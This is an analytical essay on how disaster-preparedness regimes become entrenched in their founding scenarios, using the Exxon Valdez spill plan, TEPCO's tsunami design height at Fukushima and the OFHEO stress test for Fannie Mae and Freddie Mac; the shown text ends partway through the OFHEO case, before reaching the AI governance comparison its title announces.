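# How preparedness institutions become locked into their founding scenario, and whether AI governance shows the same mechanisms

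## What it means for a preparedness scenario to become fixed

Disaster preparedness means preventing a class of disaster or limiting the harm it does. A preparedness regime is the set of laws, organizations, budgets, plans, tests and exercises that governments and companies create for this purpose. Its designers start from a picture of the disaster, and in some well-studied cases the people in charge kept that picture even after they had received good evidence against it. Those cases are relevant to AI because AI developers and governments now write such pictures into their rules for dangerous AI systems.

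The plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, is one example. Tankers load there from the trans-Alaska pipeline, which the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company ran for seven oil companies, and Alyeska had the main duty of responding to a spill. On 24 March 1989 the supertanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in the sound and lost about 260,000 barrels of oil. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke 1989) examines the contingency plan that Alyeska had issued two years earlier. The plan was 248 pages long, perhaps two-thirds of it maps and equipment lists, and worked through two spills, one of 4,000 barrels and one of 200,000. Alyeska included the larger spill only because state regulators insisted, and described it as "highly unlikely". Its planners expected 5 percent of that spill to remain in the environment. For both spills, they assumed seas under five feet, light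 winds, flawless communications and perfect coordination among a dozen or so agencies. By the third day of the *Exxon Valdez* spill, winds of 70 miles an hour were keeping boats and aircraft away from the ship.

The larger scenario was close to the actual spill in size, but Alyeska had not equipped itself for a spill that large. Its officials told the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, that they had assembled equipment and staff only for the "most likely" spill, of 42,000 to 84,000 gallons. According to GAO's *Adequacy of Preparation and Response to Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989), that was less than 1 percent of what the ship lost. The lower figure equals 1,000 barrels, the volume that Alyeska's planners had named as most likely. The smaller scenario therefore governed the response, even though the regime also had a larger one on paper.

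In *Mission Improbable* (2001), first published in 1999, Clarke later called such plans "fantasy documents" because they have no real chance of working but serve the organisation and the public as symbols of control. By his account, the accepted policy for a huge spill in the sound was a set of guesses based on cleanups of smaller spills, most of which had failed. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, explains that such plans become persuasive when managers liken a rare disaster to a familiar one, which turns an uncertainty nobody can measure into a risk that people can accept. An electrical utility, for instance, applies its storm plan to a reactor accident. Guillén also notes that Clarke does not treat these documents as the work of scheming elites, since companies, regulators, courts and protest groups all help produce them. Guillén complains that Clarke wavers on whether the documents do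 nothing or make matters worse by lowering vigilance, and suspects the latter. Clarke and Perrow lean the same way in their study of the Shoreham nuclear plant, where they link unrealistic plans, based on little or no experience, to the failure of high-risk organisations to learn.

A fantasy document is a plan that could not work. Describing whether anyone can get the plan changed requires separate terms.

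### Founding scenario and entrenchment

The founding scenario is the disaster a regime's designers had in mind when they first built it, including what happens, how large it is, how fast it moves and who or what causes it. Every regime needs one, because people have to decide how many feet of floating boom to order for containing oil, what to rehearse and how much to budget. After the Alaskan spill, GAO found that the country had still not settled what size of spill to prepare for or how to judge a response. GAO also looked at Delaware Bay, where responders had generally prepared for spills of up to 250,000 gallons. When 307,000 gallons spilled there, the contractors could not at first find enough people or equipment.

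Every scenario leaves something out, so an omission alone does not show that the institution is at fault. A founding scenario is entrenched when the regime still uses it to decide what to buy, rehearse and approve, even though contrary evidence has reached people who could act on it. Being wrong is not enough to make a scenario entrenched, because there may have been no evidence against it at the time, or none that reached anyone with the power to change it.

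Political scientists and economists use "path dependence" to mean that early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. Nearly every preparedness regime is path dependent in that sense, since its boats, training manuals and job descriptions all follow from the first plan. Entrenchment also involves knowledge. Four mechanisms can produce entrenchment, and each resembles something harmless.

### Co-dependence

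A regulator usually has fewer engineers and less data than the companies it oversees, so it asks them for the analysis. The companies need the regulator's approval to operate and its reputation to reassure the public. Once the regulator has approved the scenario, neither side gains by questioning it. The scenario is now partly the regulator's own work, and reopening it would mean admitting that the earlier approval was unsound.

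Much of this fits Alaska, where oil supplied 85 percent of the state government's budget. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation approved Alyeska's plan and, according to Clarke, developed none of its own. Its commissioner, Dennis Kelso, said afterwards that regulators had "placed too much trust in industry". Clarke concludes that greed cannot be the whole explanation, because the plan also suited bodies that did not profit from it.

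Co-dependence is a weaker claim than regulatory capture, in which an industry turns an agency to its own ends at the public's expense. In co-dependence, both parties may act in good faith, and each needs the other. An observer can recognise it when the regulator has no analysis of the scenario except the company's, and when it softens or delays findings that would strain the relationship. A regulator that consults industry only because industry holds the data can look much the same. The difference shows when the company's data stop supporting its conclusion, or when an outsider offers a different analysis, because a regulator that was only consulting will then take up the challenge. The Alaskan record is mixed on this point. The state forced the 200,000-barrel scenario into the plan over Alyeska's objections, but then approved a plan whose equipment did not match it.

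### Scenario reuse

Planners write a scenario, and their colleagues base an exercise on it. Staff train for the exercise and pass it, and someone reports the pass as proof of readiness. A few years later, the same passes become a reason to keep the scenario. Scenario reuse is the practice of measuring readiness with tests derived from the scenario whose adequacy is in question.

A little arithmetic shows what goes wrong. Suppose that an official gives a probability of 0.7 to the statement that the scenario is adequate, meaning that a regime built on it could handle the disasters that are likely to come. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the official should hold after a pass:

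P(adequate | pass) = P(pass | adequate) × P(adequate) / P(pass)

If the exercise comes directly from the scenario, the staff face the event they trained for and pass with probability 0.9 whether or not the scenario is adequate. The official therefore learns nothing about the scenario's adequacy, and the probability that it is adequate stays at 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.7. A failure, or even ten passes in a row, would also leave it at 0.7.

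Someone outside the regime could instead base the exercise on other material, such as accidents in other countries. The staff would still pass with probability 0.9 if the scenario is adequate, but with probability 0.3 if it is not. A pass would raise the official's belief that the scenario is adequate to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.09) = 0.875, and a failure would lower it to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.21) = 0.25.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the ratio between the two chances of passing. Most real exercises fall between fully independent and fully reused. With chances of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, a pass raises the belief only from 0.7 to about 0.72. An official who treats a reused exercise as independent makes a serious error, because their belief will rise from 0.7 to 0.875 after one pass, about 0.95 after two and 0.98 after three, all without any evidence. The difference in what a failure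 implies may also help explain why independent exercises are unpopular. Anyone who orders one accepts a 28 percent chance of a failure that should shake confidence in the whole plan, whereas failing a reused exercise (a 10 percent chance) reflects only on the staff.

The sign of scenario reuse is that the size, timing and conditions of every test come from the plan, and officials cite the results in defence of the plan. Basing exercises on the plan is harmless by itself. A crew has to rehearse its own procedures, and such an exercise is the right way to find out whether people can lay boom or answer the radio. It becomes a problem when somebody uses the results to draw a conclusion about the scenario. The mechanism was largely missing in Prince William Sound because, as officials of Alyeska and the Coast Guard told GAO, nobody had held a realistic field exercise for a major spill there.

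### Named-threat budgets

Some preparedness funding must be spent wholly or mainly on a specified threat. The agency that receives it buys specialised equipment, hires specialists and signs contracts with suppliers. These specialists and suppliers know the threat well and earn their living from it, and when the next budget is set they can point to an existing programme with results. A hazard that nobody specified has no programme, and often no official responsible for requesting one. New evidence about that hazard may therefore persuade everyone who reads it without changing how the money is spent.

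A scenario shows signs of being fixed when an official wants to prepare for another hazard but the wording of a law or grant prevents it, or when the official gets around the wording by presenting that hazard as a case of the named one. Legislatures have good reasons to restrict money to a named threat, since they want to know what they are paying for and to keep agencies from spending the money on unrelated things. The threat may also deserve its budget. Earmarking is prudent rather than entrenched if someone compares the named threat with others from time to time and can shift money as a result.

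A shortage of money is different from a fixed scenario, and the Alaskan case shows only a shortage. James Woodle, a former Coast Guard commander who was Alyeska's marine superintendent at the port of Valdez until 1984, described "a cut, cut, cut operation" in *Alaska Oil Co-op Accused of Plan to Ignore Spills* (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Alyeska was short of equipment for large spills because its managers had not bought it, although no statute or grant prevented them from doing so.

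### Dismissal of outlier evidence

Outlier evidence consists of data, precursor events or expert warnings that the founding scenario does not predict. People who believe in the scenario tend to count a quiet year in its favour, attribute a near miss to special circumstances, and attribute a warning to the temperament of the person who gave it. Clarke calls this the disqualification heuristic, a habit of mind that filters out bad information and highlights the good. When Vice-Admiral Clyde Robbins of the Coast Guard heard about the *Exxon Valdez*, he said, "That's impossible. We have the perfect system." Clarke observes that organisations with this habit frequently exclude dissenters from decisions as well. In time the habit becomes procedure, and the organisation presumes a risk harmless until someone proves otherwise.

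Alaska's twelve years without a catastrophic tanker spill were rather weak evidence that the trade was safe. Tankers had crossed Prince William Sound safely more than 8,700 times, according to the Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990), the state's official inquiry. Studies for the commission put the expected rate of such disasters in the Valdez trade at about one in 11,600 transits, or one every 13 years. At that rate, 8,700 transits in a row would pass without a disaster almost half the time ((1 − 1/11,600)^8,700 ≈ 0.47). Officials can't be blamed for lacking an estimate made after the spill, but they could have asked how long a clean record would have to be before it was strong evidence of safety.

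Most outliers are noise, and planners could not finish a plan if they redrew it after every alarming letter, so setting aside a weak warning is ordinary competence. Officials dismiss a warning, in the sense used here, when they demand much more proof for evidence against the scenario than for evidence supporting it, or when they reject the warning without recording a reason. Clarke contrasts this with air safety, where inspectors welcome even inaccurate accident reports because they may expose a failure that no one had thought of.

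### Three questions for each case

In hindsight, any failed plan can look like the result of stubbornness. To avoid that bias, we can ask whether contrary evidence existed at the time, whether it reached someone able to act on it, and what stopped the plan from changing. These questions apply equally to an oil terminal and to Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima.

Alyeska's plan gave an assurance that the company could clean up 100,000 barrels in under 48 hours, and there was already evidence against it. In 1984 Woodle wrote to Alyeska's president, who was able to act on the warning, that there was serious doubt whether the company could clean up even a medium-sized spill. In 1988 Theo Polasek, its vice president of operations, wrote in a company briefing paper that a fast response in the middle of the sound was not possible with the equipment it had. Both documents became public through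 a congressional subcommittee, and the Los Angeles Times compared them with the plan's assurance.

It is harder to say what stopped the change, and the parties disagreed about it. Woodle blamed tight budgets. The subcommittee's chairman, George Miller, accused the owners of secretly deciding in 1988 not to respond to spills as the plan required. Alyeska's spokeswoman denied this and said the message he relied on concerned a future plan. The Coast Guard believed it had no authority to dictate what size of spill a company must plan for. Whether or not Miller's charge is true, the case counts as entrenchment because of the two internal warnings and the state regulator's reliance on the company's own assessment.

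Entrenchment describes how people treated evidence before the event, so a regime can be entrenched even if a better plan would have done only moderately well. An expert advising GAO estimated that even in ideal conditions, with all the extra equipment in place by August 1989, crews could have recovered only 35 to 45 percent of the oil.

Two weeks after the spill, Alaska's governor, Steve Cowper, gave Alyeska 38 days to set up a system that could handle a spill of the same size, and threatened to close the terminal otherwise. This account comes from *How Alaskans reimagined oil spill prevention and response*, a history from PWSRCAC, the citizens' council that now watches over the sound. A public official therefore had the power to make Alyeska prepare, but used it only after the disaster. The order also replaced the old founding scenario with a new one based on the size of the last accident.

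Such orders are less common than reports. In *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland (2009) extends Clarke's term to the "lessons learned" papers that follow a disaster, which he thinks mostly serve to prove that some authority has "done something". In a later summary, *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*, he sorts official responses into five patterns. Governments may change policy without investigating, investigate for show, adopt changes unrelated to the findings, investigate well and then do nothing, or investigate carefully and make changes that follow from the findings. He counts only the last as learning. His example is the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, after which NASA required much closer inspection of heat shields. *Lessons We Don't Learn*, a study of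 American after-action reports, found dozens that called for a sound command structure, one disaster after another. To tell whether a regime has given up its scenario, an observer has to look at what it buys, tests and requires afterwards.

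## Japan's nuclear regulator and the tsunami assumption

At Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power station on Japan's Pacific coast, much of the founding scenario was the height of the tsunami that the plant had to survive. This height was part of the plant's design basis, the set of events that a regulator requires a plant to withstand. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the station's outside power. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami more than twice the design height flooded the emergency generators, the seawater pumps and much of the electrical equipment. Three reactor cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

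The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated it. A second public body, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), wrote safety guidelines. Outsiders know a good deal about their dealings with one another because a parliamentary inquiry, NAIIC, could demand documents and TEPCO's engineers later testified at a criminal trial.

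### The design height

TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011), a chronology issued after the accident, begins with the tsunami height of 3.122 metres that the company used to obtain its permits between 1966 and 1972. TEPCO took this height from the tsunami that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960.

By the late 1990s, planning for a single historical tsunami no longer seemed enough. After a tsunami struck Hokkaido in 1993, seven ministries and agencies advised coastal planners to consider both the largest tsunami on record and the largest that a plausible earthquake could cause. Nuclear plants had no standard method for doing this. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers formed a subcommittee in 1999 to write one and published it in February 2002, according to the society's own account, *Present State of Approaches for Ensuring Safety against Tsunami*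 (2020). The method identifies where earthquakes could occur and models the waves they would send towards a plant. For Fukushima Daiichi it gave wave heights of 5.4 to 5.7 metres, and TEPCO responded by raising pumps and making buildings more watertight.

The calculated tsunami height depends heavily on which earthquakes go into the model. According to TEPCO's chronology, no tsunami had happened before in the deep trench off Fukushima Prefecture, so nobody had a model of one starting there. The design height therefore rested on the assumption that an area with no recorded tsunami would not produce one.

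NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) criticises how this method became the standard. The commission found that the society had settled on it through an unclear process, with improper involvement by the electric power companies, and that NISA then accepted it without examining its validity. The method was conventional enough that the International Atomic Energy Agency and the American nuclear regulator both cited it, but NISA had no analysis of its own to judge the choice of earthquakes.

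| Date | Basis | Height in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | Chilean tsunami of 1960, used for the permits | 3.1 |
| February 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.4–5.7 |
| Spring 2008 | TEPCO's trial calculation, which it did not adopt | up to 15.7 |
| February 2009 | Civil engineers' method with newer seabed and tide data | 5.4–6.1 |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual wave near the tide gauge, by TEPCO's later analysis | about 13 |

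TEPCO measures these heights from a local port datum, 0.727 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. It also found signs that the water had reached 16 to 17 metres in some south-western parts of the site.

A few metres of wave height made a great difference because of the plant's layout. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) describes two "cliff edges", points at which a slightly higher wave does vastly more damage. A wave about a metre above the design height would have disabled the pumps that carried away the reactors' heat. The ground lay at 10 metres for Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres for Units 5 and 6, and a wave that rose a metre above it and stayed there for some time would have knocked out both the alternating-current and the direct-current supply. Some engineers in TEPCO's nuclear department took this for granted.

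### The evidence against the design height

The premise about the trench was challenged within months. At the end of July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, concluding that a tsunami-generating earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere from Sanriku in the north to Boso, near Tokyo, including off Fukushima. The civil engineers' society considered the assessment in a study of probabilistic methods that ran from 2003 to 2005. TEPCO followed that study, ran a trial analysis and presented it at an engineering conference, but left the design height unchanged.

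A probabilistic method estimates the yearly chance that a tsunami will exceed a given height, and combines the views of experts who disagree. By Okuyama's account, TEPCO knew in December 2004 that the chance of a wave topping the ground at Units 1 to 4 was slightly below one in 100,000 a year. Nuclear designers commonly disregard only events rarer than one in a million a year. In the summer of 2008, senior management received a curve showing a chance of about one in 1,000 a year that a wave would exceed the design height, or roughly 4 percent over forty years of operation (1 − 0.999^40 ≈ 0.04). By the end of 2010, TEPCO's engineers may have known of an estimate that put the yearly chance of a wave topping the ground at nearly one in 10,000.

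TEPCO had given the public a very different figure, reporting that the containment vessels of Units 1 to 4 would fail 1.0 to 1.5 times in 100 million years. That calculation left out earthquakes and tsunamis. TEPCO says in its defence that the method for tsunamis was still under development in March 2011. NAIIC found that the company had cited low probabilities as a reason to do nothing and the uncertainty of probabilistic methods as a reason to postpone countermeasures. This is a fairly clear case of dismissing outlier evidence, because TEPCO relied on the technique when it favoured the scenario and treated it as too immature when it did not.

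NAIIC found that from 2006 both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power, and that a wave above the society's estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage a core. NISA gave no specific instructions. It also published nothing about its evaluation and kept no record of it, so outsiders could not learn of the danger and question the response.

In September 2006 the NSC had also revised its seismic guideline, which now dealt explicitly with tsunamis, and NISA told operators to check their existing plants against it. TEPCO's interim report of March 2008 left the tsunami assessment for the final report. That report was due in June 2009, but TEPCO decided internally to move the deadline to January 2016, and NISA did not enforce the original date.

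The check did, however, lead TEPCO's civil engineers to a new estimate of tsunami height. Around December 2007, the group responsible for tsunami assessment concluded that it would have to include the government's 2002 assessment. In spring 2008, an engineering firm in the TEPCO group used that assessment to calculate a wave of up to 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. The civil engineers started to study breakwaters and seawalls.

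On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the civil engineers' society to research the assessment and to keep the existing design height until the results arrived. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the second-ranking manager of the nuclear asset management department, later told prosecutors that he had thought it unrealistic to build for 15.7 metres. He admitted that there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers. The head of the department, Masao Yoshida, who commanded the plant during the accident, called himself "almost an amateur" on the subject. Toshiaki Sakai, who managed the engineers, regarded the decision as "buying time".

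A year later the civil engineers proposed a team drawn from several departments, since they knew about seawalls but not about reactors. Sakai consulted the manager responsible for the seismic design of components, who asked how they could approach busy manufacturers without a settled water level. Sakai had to agree, because TEPCO could not design countermeasures without a height, and Muto had sent that question away for study.

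He had sent it to the society whose method was in doubt. This partly resembles scenario reuse, although the society could have changed its method. Toshimichi Kaneto, one of the civil engineers, expected that the society would still find a tsunami of a certain size and that TEPCO would eventually have to build something.

In July 2008, staff from another operator, the Japan Atomic Power Company, attended a meeting at which a TEPCO engineer explained that TEPCO was coordinating internally on the basis that the 2002 assessment should be taken into account. Between December 2008 and September 2009, Japan Atomic Power spent 33 million yen on waterproofing doors and related work at its Tokai Daini plant. Seawater entered that site in 2011, and the reactor shut down safely. The wave was lower there than at Fukushima Daiichi, so the comparison does not prove that better doors would have saved Fukushima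 Daiichi, but it shows that an operator under the same regulator could take cheap precautions before anyone had settled the final tsunami height to plan for.

Research on the Jogan tsunami of 869, which had flooded a long stretch of the coast north of the plant, raised the same doubts about the design height. In 2008 TEPCO received a draft paper on the tsunami from a researcher named Satake, ran a trial calculation, and later asked the civil engineers' society to consider the Jogan earthquake too. In June 2009 the subject came up in a joint working group reviewing TEPCO's interim report. In its evaluation the next month, NISA asked for appropriate responses based on research into Jogan, and TEPCO explained the matter to NISA in August and September.

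The geological evidence had gaps. Satake's published paper said that more surveys were necessary to establish where the earthquake had occurred, and TEPCO found no tsunami sediment when it searched the south of Fukushima Prefecture. It was reasonable to do more research, but much less reasonable for TEPCO to leave the power supply exposed in the meantime.

Shortly before the accident, the government's earthquake researchers were preparing a second edition of their assessment. A draft warned that huge tsunamis had hit the coast from Miyagi to central Fukushima several times. A NISA examiner had told TEPCO that the agency might issue instructions to operators, depending on the announcement. At a closed meeting on 3 March 2011, TEPCO asked the education ministry, which hosted the researchers' secretariat, to change text that could suggest that earthquakes like Jogan had occurred repeatedly.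 The draft of 8 March added a sentence saying that the data were insufficient to tell. TEPCO maintains that it asked only for a correct description, and the uncertainty was real. Okuyama objects that an interested company got a scientific statement changed in private. TEPCO's chronology lists no explanation to NISA of the 15.7-metre calculation before March 2011.

### What the regulator and the industry needed from each other

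Co-dependence is easiest to see in how NISA handled station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. According to NAIIC, NISA told the operators that they did not need to consider a blackout because the probability was small and other measures were in place. It then asked them to write a report explaining why considering it was unnecessary. NISA thus relied on the companies that benefited from its conclusion to justify it. NAIIC used its legal powers to obtain evidence of this after NISA failed to answer several requests.

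NISA lacked its own expertise and was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. TEPCO let METI take public responsibility for nuclear safety while using its close relations with officials to weaken the rules. Both sides had assured the public that nuclear power was safe. NAIIC concluded that this gave them a shared interest in avoiding any finding that might shut down a reactor or help opponents in court.

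The companies usually negotiated through their lobby, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. In 1991 an NSC panel decided that operators should design their own measures against severe accidents, meaning accidents that damage the reactor core. These measures covered internal causes such as human error but not earthquakes or tsunamis. Some of the equipment installed for severe accidents was weaker than the equipment for normal operation. Around 2010 the regulators began to favour binding rules, as other countries had, and the federation lobbied hard to slow the change. According to NAIIC, the operators wanted to reduce the risk of lawsuits and feared that having to upgrade existing reactors would interrupt their operation.

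At its central risk meetings, TEPCO discussed losing public trust and running reactors for fewer hours, but it never listed a severe accident among the risks. TEPCO explained that the plant department was responsible for nuclear safety.

The NSC had its own reasons to protect its repeated assurances to residents that the plants were safe. When it began revising its disaster-preparedness guidelines in 2006 to match new international standards, it worried that residents would ask why they now needed more protection, and that their concern might spread to a disputed plan to burn plutonium fuel. The revision was still unfinished in March 2011. NISA also failed to pass on to TEPCO the measures in an American security order issued after the 11 September 2001 attacks. NAIIC believes those measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them.

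NAIIC calls the relationship both "collusion" and "regulatory capture". Much of the evidence supports these charges, which are stronger than co-dependence, but capture does not explain everything. The NSC feared alarming residents because of promises that public bodies had made, and that fear would have discouraged new rules even without a lobby.

The emergency drills show scenario reuse. The government's annual exercises did not assume a severe accident, or a nuclear accident combined with a natural disaster, even after the 2007 Niigata earthquake made that combination an obvious concern. NAIIC found that the drills lost substance as they grew and had become largely cosmetic. Participants said the drills were useless when the accident came.

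The cabinet appointed a separate inquiry, the Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. Its *Wrap-up and Recommendations* explains that the emergency manual behind these arrangements assumed a working emergency centre near the plant. The centre did not function adequately, so the response in the manual could not go ahead. The drill scenario also included the step in which the prime minister delegates some of his powers to a local headquarters. During the accident, NISA's staff prepared the document but missed the chance to have him approve it, and never completed the step. Officials therefore failed at something they had rehearsed as well as at what the exercises left out, which makes it harder to blame the scenario for everything that went wrong.

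Budgets tied to named threats played no visible part in this case. TEPCO was free to spend its own money on watertight doors or portable power supplies, and Okuyama puts the cost of other operators' precautions at tens of millions to billions of yen.

### Disagreement about blame and foresight

NAIIC's report gives two explanations of the accident that are hard to reconcile. In the preface, its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, calls the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and attributes it to ingrained habits of Japanese culture, such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. He adds that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have produced the same result. In its conclusions, the commission instead finds the root causes in organisations and regulation, and says that replacing individuals would not solve the problem.

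Okuyama's account gives the cultural view some support. Engineers at TEPCO rarely got to speak to senior managers, and Sakai encouraged his subordinates to take up smoking so that they could meet them in the smoking room. He also scolded a colleague for bringing a proposal to a meeting before quietly winning over most of the departments. But TEPCO's civil engineers repeatedly questioned the design height, and Japan Atomic Power acted on similar information. Okuyama compares Muto's decision with the American decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when managers at a rocket manufacturer overruled their engineers. The Alaskan oil regulators also trusted a company's assessment too much. National habits may have weakened dissent at TEPCO, but this kind of failure can happen without them.

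The cabinet's committee was more restrained than NAIIC. It named the earthquake and tsunami as the major direct causes, then listed the factors that made the accident so serious, including insufficient preparation by both TEPCO and NISA. The introduction to *Yotaro Hatamura*, a PBS interview with the committee's chairman, notes the committee's earlier finding that the risks from tsunamis had been underestimated for years.

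In 2012 TEPCO reported that its staff had never imagined such an event and could not have done so. In a 2013 reform plan, it conceded that waterproof battery rooms or backup power sources might have prevented the worst, but in later litigation it again described its precautions as appropriate to the knowledge of the time. TEPCO also argues that the wave far exceeded anything predicted and that the 2008 calculation was a trial for reference only. The calculation did assume a smaller earthquake than the one that came, but its highest wave was well above the ground at Units 1 to 4, and a wave at that level was enough to cut the power.

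Judges have also disagreed. In March 2017 the Maebashi District Court awarded evacuees partial compensation and held that raising the air intakes, or placing generators and switchgear on higher ground, would have kept the cooling systems working. In June 2022 the Supreme Court found the state not liable in a group of similar cases. The majority reasoned that the tsunami was so much larger than the 2002 assessment implied that protective works ordered by the government would probably not have prevented the accident. The majority did not decide whether officials could have foreseen the danger.

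A month later the Tokyo District Court ruled for TEPCO's shareholders and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The court considered the 2002 assessment reliable enough to require action, and thought that making buildings watertight could have averted the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned this judgment in June 2025 because it found that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami on that scale. In the criminal case, the Tokyo District Court acquitted three of the executives in 2019, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro in March 2025.

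These rulings depend on how reliable a warning must be before a person is legally at fault for ignoring it, and on whether a particular precaution would have worked. Entrenchment is easier to establish. A regime can be entrenched even if a court acquits its managers. Here, contrary evidence reached managers who could act on it, and they kept the old tsunami height without a scientific reason for rejecting the new one.

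### The regulator created in 2012

NAIIC asked for a regulator independent of the operators, politics and the bodies promoting nuclear power. It wanted published minutes of meetings with the industry and a strict rule against officials returning to their former ministries. It also called for rules on "backfitting", the upgrading of existing reactors to meet new standards. In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the NSC. The government attached it to the environment ministry rather than METI, and a revised reactor law required operators to backfit existing reactors.

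The new powers have had effects that operators once lobbied to avoid. In March 2020 Kyushu Electric shut down a reactor at its Sendai plant because it had missed the deadline for completing a backup facility for use in a terrorist attack. In November 2024 the NRA formally refused a restart for the first time, because the operator of the Tsuruga plant could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. But upgrades are expensive, and operators have struggled to meet the standards. Some critics also think the old organisational culture has survived the reform.

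Chubu Electric applied to restart two reactors at its Hamaoka plant, which stands above a major subduction zone on the Pacific coast, and had to estimate the strongest ground motion the plant might experience. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company claimed to have collected 20 seismic waves at random and selected data close to their average, but had asked a contractor to choose favourable data from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. With that many to choose from, a company can find a low result and present it as typical.

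The NRA did not detect this from the submission. An official of its secretariat dated the selection to 2018, according to Adnkronos' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud*, and the NRA approved the resulting acceleration estimate of 1,200 gal in September 2023. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026) reports that the NRA learned of the problem in February 2025 from a whistleblower, through a reporting system provided by the reactor law. RTHK (2026) reports that the NRA then investigated and suspended its review of the plant in late December. Chubu Electric's president disclosed the matter on 5 January 2026 and promised a third-party investigation.

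The NRA thus still depended on an operator's data for a central design assumption, and for about seven years neither its reviewers nor the company exposed the selection. It responded to the warning quite differently from NISA. It opened an inquiry, discussed the case in public, and did not ask the company for a rationale that would let the approval stand. Its chairman called the selection a fabrication and, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric N-Plant Screening to Be Scrapped*, said that the screening would have to start again. On 14 January the authority announced that it would order a detailed report from Chubu Electric and pause the review, according to The Star's *Japan regulator to pause Chubu Electric nuclear power plant review pending report* (2026).

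## The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The American regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had more expertise than Japan's nuclear regulator, which accepted a tsunami standard it had not examined. The American regulator built its own model of a disaster in the housing market, following a formula that Congress had put into law. It then kept the core of that model unchanged while the mortgage market became less and less like the one in the model.

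Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that Congress chartered to keep money flowing to home buyers. They buy mortgages from banks and other lenders, who can then lend the money again. They borrow to finance the mortgages they keep and bundle the rest into securities for investors. For a fee of roughly 0.2 percent a year, they guarantee the payments on those securities, so they bear the loss if a borrower defaults. By June 2008 the two companies held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans.

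Investors lent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at low interest rates because they expected the government to rescue the companies, although no law promised this. In 1987 Congress had authorised $4 billion to bail out another government-sponsored enterprise, the Farm Credit System. In 1992 it passed an act to limit the risk to taxpayers and created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to enforce it.

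The act's main tool was capital, the amount by which a company's assets exceed its debts, which absorbs losses before creditors suffer any. One rule required capital of at least 2.5 percent of assets plus 0.45 percent of guarantees. The other required a stress test, which calculates how much a company would lose on its actual holdings in a severe downturn, and therefore how much capital it needs to survive. OFHEO described itself as among the first financial regulators to set capital this way, years before the bank stress tests that followed the 2008 crisis. Congress wanted the test by December 1994. OFHEO issued the final rule in September 2001 and began enforcing it in the third quarter of 2002.

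### How the test worked

The founding scenario was a regional property slump. The act required OFHEO to find the worst losses on mortgages made over at least two consecutive years in neighbouring states that together had at least 5 percent of the country's population. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. The test assumed losses on a related scale nationwide.

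Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, describe the calculation in detail. OFHEO began with a statistical model of what borrowers do. In any quarter a borrower may default, pay off the loan early or carry on paying, and the model gives the chance of default as

P(default) = e^D / (1 + e^D + e^R)

D is the loan's score for default, and R is its score for early repayment. Each score is a sum of published numbers that depend on features of the loan, such as its age, its original size relative to the value of the house, and whether the buyer was an investor. OFHEO estimated these numbers from a sample of mortgages made between 1979 and 1997.

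The model used house prices to estimate the probability that a house was now worth less than its loan. OFHEO did not know the current value of each house, so it adjusted the original value by the average price change in the area. It then calculated the probability as Φ(ln(L)/σ), where L is the loan divided by the estimated value, σ measures how widely individual prices scatter around the average, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.2 and the loan is 80 percent of the estimated value, the probability is about 13 percent. If prices then fall by a fifth, the loan equals the estimated value and the probability rises to 50 percent. With OFHEO's published numbers, that rise multiplies the odds of defaulting rather than continuing to pay by e^(0.806 + 0.181), or about 2.7. But the model put every probability above 35 percent in a single category, so a further fall in prices would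 not have raised this borrower's predicted risk of default.

OFHEO adjusted the model to fit the losses in the four states. Every quarter, it used the model to simulate ten years of the companies' current mortgages under two interest-rate paths. On one path the yield on ten-year government bonds rose by up to 75 percent, and on the other it fell by up to half, with a general limit of six percentage points. The yield changed during the first year and stayed at its new level for the other nine. Either change could hurt the companies. When rates rise, they pay more to borrow while their existing mortgages still earn the old rates, and when rates fall, borrowers refinance and the companies must reinvest the money at lower rates.

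In the ten-year test, house prices followed the path they had taken between 1984 and 1993 in the Census Bureau's West South Central division, and the companies honoured existing commitments but took on no new business. For each of the two interest-rate paths, OFHEO added up fees and other income, subtracted losses on defaults, and calculated how much capital would keep the company solvent in every quarter. The capital requirement was the larger of the two results, plus 30 percent for bad management and other operating failures.

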